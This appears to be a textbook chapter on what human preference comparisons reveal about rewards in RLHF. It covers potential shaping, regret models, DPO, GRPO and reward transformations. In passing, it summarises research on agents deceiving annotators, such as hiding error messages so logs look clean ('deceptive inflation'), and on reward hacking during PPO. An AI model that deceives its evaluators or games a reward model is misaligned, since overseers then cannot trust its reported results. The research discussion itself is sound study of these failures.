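So far we have scored each response as a whole, but reinforcement learning often needs a reward for each step an agent takes. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the agent visits and actions it takes. Its *return* is the sum of its step rewards, sometimes with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later steps count less. If annotators compare trajectories and follow the Bradley-Terry formula with returns as the scores, their choices determine the difference between any two returns. The step rewards are harder to recover because many different step rewards give the same returns.

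### Two step rewards with the same return

Suppose an agent answers the question about South Africa's president in two steps, first searching the web and then writing a reply. The step rewards (2, 0) give all the credit to the search, and (0, 2) give it all to the reply. With a discount factor of 1, both give the trajectory a return of 2, so no comparison of complete trajectories can distinguish them.

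The change from one to the other is an instance of *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. We give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, with $\Phi = 0$ for states where the task has ended. The new reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Let the potential be 0 at the start, −2 after the search and 0 at the end. The reward for the search becomes $2 + (-2) - 0 = 0$, and the reward for the reply becomes $0 + 0 - (-2) = 2$.

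The potentials of intermediate states always cancel. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, a trajectory from $s_0$ to $s_T$ with return $G$ has the shaped return $G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the task has ended at $s_T$, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent can't influence where it starts, so shaping never changes which policy is best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also proves the converse, that two step rewards differ by potential shaping if their returns differ by the same constant on all trajectories from a state.

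A comparison that includes a segment from the middle of a trajectory can distinguish the two rewards. Suppose we show annotators the search alone and the reply alone, and they choose by the reward within each segment. They pick the search 88% of the time with (2, 0) and 12% with (0, 2). The reply segment starts after the search, where the potential is −2, so the potentials no longer cancel.

### What each kind of data determines

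Skalse and colleagues worked out what remains undetermined for several kinds of unlimited data, assuming finitely many states and actions and a known discount factor below 1. Their results use three classes of changes to the reward:

- **Potential shaping with a constant initial potential.** Every state in which the agent can start has the same potential $k$. Other states can have any potential, except that it is zero once the task has ended.
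- **Masking of unreachable transitions.** The reward can take any value on transitions that the agent can never make from a permitted starting state.
- **Positive scaling.** All rewards change by the same positive factor.

In the table, a complete trajectory is one that is possible in the environment and begins in a permitted starting state.

| Unlimited data | Changes that remain undetermined |
|---|---|
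| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Shaping with $k = 0$; masking of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with any constant $k$; masking of unreachable transitions |
| Comparisons of lotteries over complete trajectories | Shaping with any constant $k$; masking of unreachable transitions; positive scaling |
| Noisy comparisons of all possible segments | Masking of impossible transitions |

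Exact returns require $k = 0$ because any other value would change them. Comparisons depend only on differences between returns, so $k$ can have any value as long as it is the same for every starting state. A potential of 0 at one starting state and −5 at another would add 5 to every return from the second. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that when two distributions of trajectories have different starting states, some shaping reverses which of them is better. For lotteries, the annotator reports only which has the higher expected return, so the scale of the reward remains undetermined. Comparisons of segments determine the most about the reward, because comparing a single step with an empty segment reveals the reward for that step.

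These results lead to an ordering of data sources by ambiguity. A source $f$ is *no more ambiguous than* $g$ if any two rewards that produce the same data under $f$ also produce the same data under $g$. $g$ can also be something we want to compute from the reward, such as the set of optimal policies. If $f$ is no more ambiguous than $g$, the ambiguity in $f$ doesn't affect what we compute. Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories meet this condition for optimal policies in a fixed environment.

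Comparisons of whole trajectories are also less ambiguous than demonstrations by someone who takes better actions more often. Suppose an action ends the task in one of two ways, each with probability one half. Rewards of 4 and 0 for the two outcomes lead to the same demonstrations as rewards of 2 and 2, because the expected reward is 2 in both cases. Comparing the outcomes directly distinguishes these reward functions. This matters if we use the reward function in another environment. If the first outcome has probability 0.9 there, the action is worth 3.6 under the first reward function and 2 under the second. Trajectory comparisons have a similar weakness, because they don't reveal the reward for a transition that was unreachable during data collection but may be reachable elsewhere.

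Combining two data sources reduces ambiguity about the reward if each source resolves some ambiguity that the other doesn't. But Skalse and colleagues found that most sources leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, and they suggest collecting data in several environments.

### Why noisy choices can be more informative

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which noiseless comparisons fail to identify the best action. An agent chooses between a safe action with reward 0 and a gamble that wins or loses with equal probability. Losing has reward −10. The agent should gamble if winning has reward 11, since the gamble is then worth 0.5 on average, but not if winning has reward 9, since it is then worth −0.5. Annotators who never make a mistake rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both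 cases, so their rankings cannot show whether the agent should gamble.

Bradley-Terry noise solves this problem, as it does for single responses. We divide all the rewards by ten to make the error rates visible. Bradley-Terry annotators then prefer safety to losing 73% of the time. They prefer winning to safety 75% of the time if winning has a reward of 1.1, and 71% of the time if it has a reward of 0.9. The agent should gamble exactly when annotators prefer winning to safety more often than they prefer safety to losing.

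With the original rewards, annotators comparing winning with safety would make only about 17 mistakes per million comparisons in one case and 123 in the other. This difference could in principle distinguish the two cases, but nobody could collect enough labels to detect it. What the comparisons reveal also depends on the kind of noise. If an annotator clicks the wrong button one time in ten, regardless of what she sees, her choices reveal only the order of the returns. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise.

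### When noiseless comparisons are enough

Noiseless comparisons can determine more if there are enough trajectories. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider every infinite sequence of states and actions, including those that cannot occur in the environment. They prove that if two reward functions rank all these sequences identically and $\gamma \ge 0.5$, each return function is a positive affine transformation of the other. The ranking alone therefore gives cardinal information, which a ranking of options without internal structure never does.

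A case with one state and three actions shows how this is possible. Let the worst action have reward 0 and the best have reward 1, and let $b$ be the unknown reward of the middle action. With $\gamma = 0.5$, repeating the middle action forever returns $2b$. If the annotator finds this exactly as good as taking the best action twice and the worst action ever after, which returns $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$, then $b$ must be 0.75. Sequences of best and worst actions can return any number from 0 to 2, just as binary digits can represent any number in an interval, so one of them always matches repeating the middle action. These sequences play the same role as the intermediate options in Debreu's solvability condition.

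If $\gamma$ is below 0.5, the possible returns have gaps, and a matching sequence may not exist. Skalse and Abate leave open whether their theorem needs its condition on the discount factor, but the same three actions show that it needs some such condition. With $\gamma = 0.1$, all the later steps together can change the return by at most 0.11 times the largest possible difference at the current step. So whether $b$ is 0.4 or 0.5, the first step at which two sequences differ decides which is better. Both values give the same lexicographic ranking of all sequences, but the return functions are not affine transformations of each other. The example doesn't show that the threshold must be 0.5, and practitioners nearly always use a discount factor well above that.

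The more serious limitation is that the theorem requires comparisons of trajectories that are impossible in the environment. Skalse and Abate point out that if the environment is a tree, in which the agent never returns to an earlier state, any increasing transformation of the returns is consistent with a noiseless ranking of the possible trajectories. The gamble above is a small tree. They consider the ranking of all trajectories more relevant than the ranking of possible ones, because a reward that relies on the structure of one environment would not lead to the same behaviour in another. That is a good reason when studying which goals a reward can express, but annotators normally judge only what an agent has done.

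Comparisons of whole trajectories can sometimes determine step rewards. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, collect preferences over imagined trajectories, many of which may be physically implausible. They describe each trajectory only by its totals on a few features, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, so weights fitted to whole trajectories also give a reward for each step. In our two-step example, let one feature count searches and the other count replies. Real trajectories always contain one of each, so they determine only the sum of the two weights. An imagined trajectory with a reply but no search would separate them. However, this works because the choice of features has already excluded most forms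 of potential shaping. The evaluation also compares rankings of trajectories from the same starting state, so it tests the returns but not how credit is divided between steps.

### Do people judge segments by their rewards?

All these results assume that annotators compare segments by *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within each segment. Knox and colleagues doubt this. In one of their examples, the first segment shows a car speeding toward a brick wall it has not yet hit, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because only the second contains a penalty, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

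They propose that people judge by *regret*, which measures how far a segment's actions fall short of the best available ones. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return obtainable from state $s$. If actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, the regret of a segment is

$$V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\big).$$

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and an agent is five steps from its goal. Two steps towards the goal have a partial return of −2 and end in a state with value −3, so their regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. Two steps away from it have the same partial return but end in a state with value −7, so their regret is 4. When outcomes are random, regret compares each action's expected value with that of the best action, so luck doesn't affect it. In the gamble, an annotator who judges by regret rates winning and losing equally, and prefers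 both to the safe option exactly when gambling had the higher expected value.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret determine the set of optimal policies. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have positive regret, so the segments that annotators rank highest are exactly the optimal ones. Because the data include every possible segment of a given length, the top-ranked segments show which actions are optimal in every state. The optimal policies are those that take only these actions. The proof doesn't require noise in the comparisons and works even if the discount factor is unknown.

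This identification is weaker than in the table, because it determines the best behaviour but not necessarily the reward up to shaping and scale. Regret also leaves potential shaping undetermined, even for segments that start midway, because shaping lowers the value of every state by that state's potential, which cancels the change in partial return. In our example, annotators who judge by regret would split evenly between the search and the reply if both were the best available actions.

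Knox and colleagues describe another failure of partial return, which noise does not prevent. If two segments have equal length, adding a constant to every step reward changes both sums equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. But changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step makes an agent avoid its goal, because reaching the goal stops the reward. This does not conflict with the result for complete trajectories, because they can differ in length. A three-step route to the goal scores 2 more than a five-step route when the reward is −1 per step, and 2 less when it is +1.

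The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van makes deliveries on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks had smaller effects. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. On held-out choices, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial-return model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 57% and 54% for the choice people actually made. Even with the difference in partial return held constant, people favoured segments that ended in better positions relative to where they began.

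The effect on learned behaviour was smaller. With about 180 or more preferences, rewards fitted under either assumption always led to near-optimal policies, although the regret model's policies usually performed slightly better. With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the partial-return model, which gave it some advantage.

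I find the evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a segment convincing, but it comes from one simple game whose rewards the participants had been taught. Actions in the game had predictable results, so the study did not test whether people ignore luck. Fitting a partial-return model to people who judge by regret may be less harmful than it seems. In a predictable environment, the negative regret of a single step is $R + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, which is the true reward after shaping with $V^*$ as the potential. A partial-return model can fit such choices perfectly with this shaped reward, which has the same optimal policies as the original. The remaining danger is that the reward's undetermined constant can change which policies are optimal in tasks that can end early.

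### When annotators see only part of what happened

Potential shaping changes returns only by a constant. If annotators cannot see everything the agent did, their comparisons may not determine even the returns. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an annotator who sees an observation of each trajectory, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. She then chooses between trajectories by the return she expects under that belief.

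In their example, an agent installs software and can add a command that hides error messages. A successful installation produces the same log with or without the command. Suppose the annotator thinks both equally likely when she sees that log. If the return is 5 without the command and 3 with it, the average is 4. The average is also 4 if the return is 1 without the command and 7 with it. Her choices are the same in both cases, but the second pair of returns rewards the agent for using the command. More comparisons cannot distinguish the two pairs, even if we know her beliefs perfectly.

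Lang and colleagues prove that if her beliefs are known, her choices are consistent with exactly those return functions of the form

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c,$$

where $G$ is the true return function and $c$ is a constant. The extra term $G'$ must meet two conditions. Its average under her beliefs must be zero for every possible observation, and some step reward must generate it. The second condition can eliminate the ambiguity. In another of their examples, the annotator can't tell whether a silent log means a successful installation or none at all. The only changes that she would not notice are ones that no sum of step rewards can produce, so her choices determine the returns up to a constant. Here the structure of step rewards makes identification easier.

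Standard RLHF ignores the annotator's beliefs and treats her judgments as if she had seen everything. This misspecification causes errors even when the returns are identifiable. If the learned policy is not truly optimal and the truly optimal policy does not look best to the annotator, the learned policy has at least one of two faults compared with the optimal one. It makes her overestimate its results more, or it sacrifices real value to make her underestimate them less. The paper calls the first fault *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*.

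The researchers then put the correct beliefs into the fitting procedure for four small simulated cases in which the standard method had failed. Three of the four produced the optimal policy. In one of those three, the theory had predicted that some ambiguity would remain, and the researchers attribute the success to luck. They also prove that if the returns are identifiable, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, but this helps only if someone can estimate the beliefs. For complex environments, Lang and colleagues doubt that people have beliefs about the full state, and suggest modelling their expectations about the few features that matter.

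### From the score of a response to rewards for tokens

A language model produces a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. We can treat the prompt and the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Different texts never lead to the same state, so this environment is a tree. Splitting responses into steps therefore adds no cardinal information to a noiseless ranking.

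The dispute about regret matters less when whole trajectories are compared. Knox and colleagues note that regret and partial return give the same choice probabilities when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and end with the task finished. Complete responses to the same prompt meet all three conditions, but an agent's unfinished work does not, because the task has not ended.

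The reward model often computes its single score at a token that marks the end of the response, as Lambert describes. Training can give the whole score to the last token and zero to the others, or divide it among the tokens. Suppose two divisions give every complete response the same total, and each token's reward depends only on the text up to that token. With a discount factor of 1, the two then differ by potential shaping. The potential of an unfinished text is the difference between the two running totals at that point, which is zero at the start and at the end. *TGDPO* (2025) writes the score inside the Bradley-Terry formula as a sum of token rewards, but comparisons of complete responses cannot determine the individual terms.

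Researchers nevertheless divide the score because a single reward at the end makes it hard to learn which tokens earned it. One method divides the score according to the reward model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the network draws on each token. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) objects that these weights may not reflect what a token contributed. *SCAR* (2025) uses Shapley values from game theory, which credit each piece of text with its average contribution when pieces are added in every possible order. In three language tasks, this led to faster training and higher final rewards than either attention weights or a single reward at the end. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proves that a family of additive methods preserves the optimal policy, because every policy keeps the same expected return if the token rewards always add up to the original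 score. Better training results are therefore evidence that a division helps optimisation, not that people value those tokens in those proportions.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, found that ordinary reward models do not give sensible scores to unfinished responses. Across seven models, the final score was higher for the preferred response in 84% to 94% of pairs, but the score halfway through was higher in only 48% to 60%, where 50% is chance. Training had used only the final score, so it had not constrained the earlier ones.

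His remedy adds two terms to the loss. One pulls the score of each unfinished text towards the final score, and the other pulls it towards the score one token later. Both are smallest when the score equals the expected final score given the text so far. For the largest model, accuracy halfway through the text rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy at the end stayed about the same. The change in score at each token then serves as that token's reward. When a model listed Fibonacci numbers and wrote 10 instead of 8, the score fell sharply at the mistake and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed.

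The expected final score depends on which model finishes the text. Suppose a reply scores 1 if it names Ramaphosa and 0 if it names Zuma. If the model would choose each name half the time, the expected score just before the name is 0.5, so the step reward for writing "Ramaphosa" is 0.5. If the model would choose "Ramaphosa" 90% of the time, that step reward is only 0.1. Annotators' preferences between the complete replies are the same in both cases. Nikulkov acknowledges this dependence and finds that the fitted scores only approximate the expectations they should equal.

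Labels for individual steps may therefore still help. On ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, Nikulkov's method scored 44.9 using only labels for final answers, slightly above the best comparable method at 43.2. A model trained on labels for each step scored 78.3, but it was nine times larger.

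## Which unidentified differences change the trained model?

Even unlimited comparisons cannot determine the constant added to the rewards for each prompt. Sometimes they also cannot determine the unit of reward, or they determine only the order of the responses. Some of these unidentified differences do not change the trained language model. For the KL-regularised objective, we can work out exactly which ones do.

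### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a short derivation of the solution. Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

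$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominators don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities. Let $Z$ be their sum, and define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective is then $\beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. Its probability for each response is the reference probability times $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

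This formula shows the effect of each change to the reward:

- **Adding a constant $c$ to every reward for the prompt** multiplies every numerator by $e^{c/\beta}$. It multiplies $Z$ by the same factor, so the policy stays the same.
- **Multiplying all rewards by $a > 0$** has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $a$. A developer who tries several values of $\beta$ and keeps the best one therefore compensates for an unknown unit without noticing. Aouad and colleagues make the same point when they settle for recovering utility up to scale, which is enough to determine the family of policies RLHF can produce.
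- **Any other increasing transformation** generally changes the policy in a way that no choice of $\beta$ can undo.

Suppose the reference model gives the outdated, bare and hedged answers about South Africa's president with equal probability, and $\beta = 1$. If their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy gives them about 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. Adding 10 to all three rewards doesn't change these probabilities. Doubling the original rewards changes them to about 2%, 12% and 87%, but also doubling $\beta$ to 2 restores the original probabilities.

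With rewards of 0, 1 and 4, the ranking is the same, but the probabilities are about 2%, 5% and 94%. Under the first set of rewards, the odds of bare against outdated equal the odds of hedged against bare for every $\beta$. Under the second set, they are 2.7 and 20, so changing $\beta$ cannot turn one policy into the other.

Reward gaps matter here because of the penalty. Without it, the optimal policy always gives the top-ranked response, a result that Raheja and Pochhi list as *preference collapse*. A ranking would then be enough to train a model that could learn each prompt separately.

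The constant for each prompt is harmless even if the network cannot reach $\pi^*$, because it adds the same amount to every policy's expected reward. This does not hold if the policy influences which prompts it receives. In a conversation with a score for each turn, the second prompt contains the first reply, so the policy could raise its total score by steering towards prompts with large constants, unless the constants cancel, as in potential shaping.

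### Training methods use different parts of the reward

*Best-of-n* sampling leaves the language model unchanged. It draws $n$ responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward, so only the order of the rewards within a prompt matters. With four draws from the three equally likely answers, it returns the hedged answer 80% of the time, the bare one 19% and the outdated one 1%, for both sets of rewards. The number of draws, rather than $\beta$, controls how strongly the reward affects the output. The drawback is that every query needs $n$ responses.

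Group-normalised policy gradients use more than the order of the rewards. The best-known method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Responses with positive results become more likely, and those with negative results less likely. The normalisation removes any constant added to all of a prompt's rewards and any positive factor multiplying them, but it keeps the relative sizes of the gaps. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, while 0, 1 and 4 become −0.98, −0.39 and 1.37. With only two responses, two different rewards always become −1 and 1, so only their order affects training.

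Normalisation also gives prompts similar influence on training regardless of how much their responses differ in reward. A prompt whose responses differ by 0.01 units produces updates as large as one whose responses differ by 10.

The table shows how each method responds if we change the reward function we give it.

| Change to the reward | KL-regularised objective | Best-of-n | Group normalisation |
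|---|---|---|---|
| Constant for each prompt | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| One scale factor for all prompts | Same as changing $\beta$ | No effect | No effect |
| Different scale factor for each prompt | Changes the policy | No effect | No effect |
| Other increasing transformation | Changes the policy | No effect | Changes the updates for groups of three or more |

These are statements about ideal training. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the constant doesn't affect the optimal policy, but leaving it in can make the updates very noisy and training unstable. Earlier work therefore subtracted a baseline, such as the reward of a human-written response.

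Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs no separate reward model. Solving the formula for the optimal policy for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO replaces the reward with the remaining term and adjusts the policy directly to make the recorded choices probable.

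Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. DPO uses the member of each equivalence class that satisfies $\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} = 1$. In our example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.31, −0.31 and 0.69. This normalisation depends on the reference model and $\beta$ as well as on people's preferences.

When choices are perfectly consistent, DPO's fitted gaps also grow without limit, so the policy moves towards never giving the losing response, however large $\beta$ is. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Raheja and Pochhi describe as a remedy, penalises the squared difference between each fitted gap and a target of 1. If annotators always rank our three answers the same way and every pair is equally common, IPO sets both neighbouring gaps to two thirds. The policy then has a sensible limit,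 but the equal spacing comes from the loss rather than the annotators' choices.

### Changing the reward on purpose

Since an increasing transformation can change the policy without changing the ranking, a developer can look for one that improves training. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive one from a definition of the goal. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and they want the policy to sample from the original model's responses on condition that they are good. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each response's original probability by the probability that it is good. The KL-regularised objective does exactly that, for $\beta = 1$, if the reward is

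$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big).$$

The transformed reward levels off for responses that are much better than the reference. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies them by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that people would see little difference between two such responses, and that a reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably.

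Subtracting the reference reward is essential because, under a non-linear transformation, adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes the trained policy. If we apply $\log\sigma$ directly to rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the policy gives the three answers 24%, 35% and 42% of the time. If we first add 10 to all three, the rewards fit every comparison just as well as before, but the transformed rewards are almost equal and the policy hardly moves from one third each.

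With the bare answer as the reference, the probabilities are 18%, 33% and 49%, whatever the constant. A different reference would give different figures, so the developer still has to choose what counts as good enough. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on a standard refusal as the reference. For helpfulness, they drew 64 responses per prompt and used the estimated 85th percentile of the responses' rewards.

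The same transformation helps when a developer combines two rewards. Suppose one response beats the references 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another beats them 45% and 99% of the time. Their raw rewards have the same sum. If the two judgments are independent, the sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability of being good in both respects. Training on that sum raises the odds of the balanced response relative to the other by a factor of 1.8. In experiments with small models from Google, adding transformed rewards improved combined helpfulness and harmlessness more than adding raw rewards did, at every strength of the KL penalty. Other language models judged the results, so this is indirect evidence about what people would prefer.

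*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) tested limits on the reward during training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward model's score without giving better answers. Increasing the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the score but raised the share of comparisons the policy won, and a lower ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. A ceiling also discards the order of all responses with rewards at or above it. In our example, a ceiling of 1 turns rewards of 0, 1 and 4 into 0, 1 and 1, and the probabilities become 16%, 42% and 42%.

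In the same experiments, smooth S-shaped transformations worked better with centred than uncentred rewards. Training starts from the reference model, so centred rewards begin near zero, where an S-shaped curve is steepest and the policy learns fastest. When the curve was shifted to the right, the policy learned slowly at first and hacked the reward later.

These results give good reason to transform rewards when the reward model is unreliable at the top of its range. They don't show how much better people find the best responses, because a transformation can improve the trained model simply by making it rely less on differences that the reward model estimated badly.

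### When one prompt gains at another's expense

So far we have treated each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them, so an update that improves one answer can worsen another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that 27% had a higher loss than at the start, although the average loss fell. Overfitting could explain some of these increases, but trade-offs between prompts are hard to avoid.

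In the main example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error in one answer, and model B improves the style of two others. Annotators comparing the answers prefer B's on two of the three prompts. If each style improvement is worth 0.2 units, A is far better when correcting the error is worth 100 units, but B is better when the correction is worth only 0.3. Annotators who never make mistakes would produce the same labels in both cases.

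Whitfill and Slocum prove an impossibility theorem based on this. They assume that the developer's preferences over models satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so a sum of expected rewards over prompts can represent them. If the data consist of noiseless comparisons between responses to the same prompt, no algorithm can select the developer's favourite model for every possible preference and every set of available models.

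The proof uses two models and two prompts, with each model better on a different prompt. Two developers agree about every choice within each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, and so about which model is better overall. Their data are identical, so any algorithm must select the same model for both, and that model is the wrong one for one of them.

The two developers can even agree about all lotteries over responses to each prompt. Preferences over these lotteries determine the relative sizes of the reward gaps within a prompt, but they leave each prompt with its own unit, and comparing improvements across prompts requires a common one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that the developer's preferences over models determine the reward up to one scale factor for all prompts and one additive constant for each prompt. These remaining differences need not change the model trained with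 the KL-regularised objective.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often the wrong model is selected. It also requires a trade-off among the available models. If one of them gives the best answer to every prompt, rankings are enough to identify it.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show how large the loss can be. They assume that a model learns a set of strategies in its initial training, and that later training only teaches it when to use each one. The model cannot distinguish queries well enough to always pick the best strategy. In a simple version, it must use the same strategy for three queries. Strategy A earns 1, 1 and 0, strategy B earns 0, 0 and 1, and strategy C earns 0.9 each time. C has the highest total, 2.7, but is never the best for a single query. If C earned 0.1 each time, its total would be only 0.3,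 but the strategies would rank the same on each query. Standard RLHF selects A in both cases, because A has the highest Borda count.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, for every initial model and every training algorithm, there is some utility function for which the trained model is worse than the best achievable model by a factor of at least the order of $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of strategies. This holds even if the algorithm can request unlimited noiseless comparisons during training.

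They suggest that reasoning models face this problem. Like strategy C, backtracking to check one's work is often unnecessary but occasionally corrects an answer. For each of 50 questions, mostly in mathematics and logic, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, used in place of a human annotator, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. This is plausible evidence that comparisons penalise backtracking. But both answers in each pair were correct, so the experiment leaves out cases in which backtracking determines whether the answer is correct, and human annotators might choose differently.

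### Asking how much an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask annotators for their *willingness to pay*, the largest sum they would give to replace the worse response with the better one. Five annotators provided more than 25,000 of these judgments on pairs of responses from Anthropic's dialogue data and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. They reported that each judgment took about 6–10% longer than a simple choice. Agreement was about 67% on a small set of examples that several people judged.

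The sums distinguish between comparisons that a binary label would record identically, as one win each. In one comparison, the prompt asked for common data structures, and the worse response was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The stated value of the better response was 6.34. In another, the prompt asked what people mean by "nuclear family", and both responses answered it. The stated value of the better response was 0.13.

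Whitfill and Slocum offer two comparisons with Bradley-Terry, and neither is decisive. They count it against the model that the distribution of the sums has a sharper peak and thinner tails than the logistic curve. But Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic error only in the choice between two given responses. It doesn't restrict how the true gaps vary from one pair to the next, and the distribution of the sums largely reflects that variation.

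The second comparison used a method called cardinal DPO (CDPO), which fits the reward gaps implied by the policy to the stated sums by minimising squared error. On held-out pairs, its mean squared error in predicting the sums was 56% lower than ordinary DPO's. This suggests that the sums follow a learnable pattern that DPO did not recover from choices. But a model trained to predict sums should have an advantage in this test, because it also learns their typical size.

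The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for annotators to say which model they preferred overall. CDPO and DPO each used an annotator's judgments of single answers to select a model from the pair. In 401 trials, CDPO selected a model at least as good as the alternative 90% of the time, and DPO did so 83% of the time. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33% (both count as right if the annotator was indifferent). So the sums helped predict how people weigh one prompt against another.

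CDPO had a larger advantage over DPO in a simulation where a reward model supplied the true values. CDPO trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral on the exact reward gaps, while DPO trained it on only their signs. CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. These conditions are ideal for CDPO, and they are also unfavourable to Bradley-Terry because the simulated choices contained no noise from which to infer the size of a gap.

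The results with real annotators and full training were weaker:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Favours the preferred response when the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

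CDPO did better on the pairs that people valued most and worse on style, as the theory predicts. But most of these figures are close to 50%, which is what guessing would give for the first four measures. They also depend heavily on $\beta$. The figures in the first row are 50% for DPO and 65% for CDPO with $\beta = 0.01$, and 34% for both with $\beta = 0.25$. Whitfill and Slocum give no measure of uncertainty for this experiment, so I would put more weight on the trials with three prompts.

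### Does choice frequency measure importance?

Defenders of Bradley-Terry can reply that the impossibility theorem assumes annotators never make mistakes. If choices are noisy in the way Bradley-Terry assumes, only the harmless constants remain unknown, and rewards have the same unit across prompts. Whitfill and Slocum object that most pairs have just one label, but more labels would solve this estimation problem.

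Their more serious objection is that Bradley-Terry assigns similar reward gaps to two improvements when people prefer them at similar rates, even if one matters much more. For example, nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with it, and nearly everyone will prefer accurate medical information to dangerous advice.

The fitted rewards can even put differences in the wrong order of importance. Suppose 99% of annotators notice a spelling mistake and choose the response without it, but only 80% choose the response with the correct dose of a medicine, because the wrong dose is hard to spot. The reward gaps are 4.6 for the spelling and 1.4 for the dose. A model that had to choose between the two improvements would correct the spelling.

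Choice frequency measures importance as well as reliability only if people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, in exactly the proportion the link function assumes. That might be a reasonable approximation for shoppers spending their own money, but there is less reason to expect it of annotators, who don't have to live with the answers they choose. Zhao and colleagues also doubt that noise consistently indicates the strength of preferences, and note that the noise assumptions behind Bradley-Terry are mostly unverifiable.

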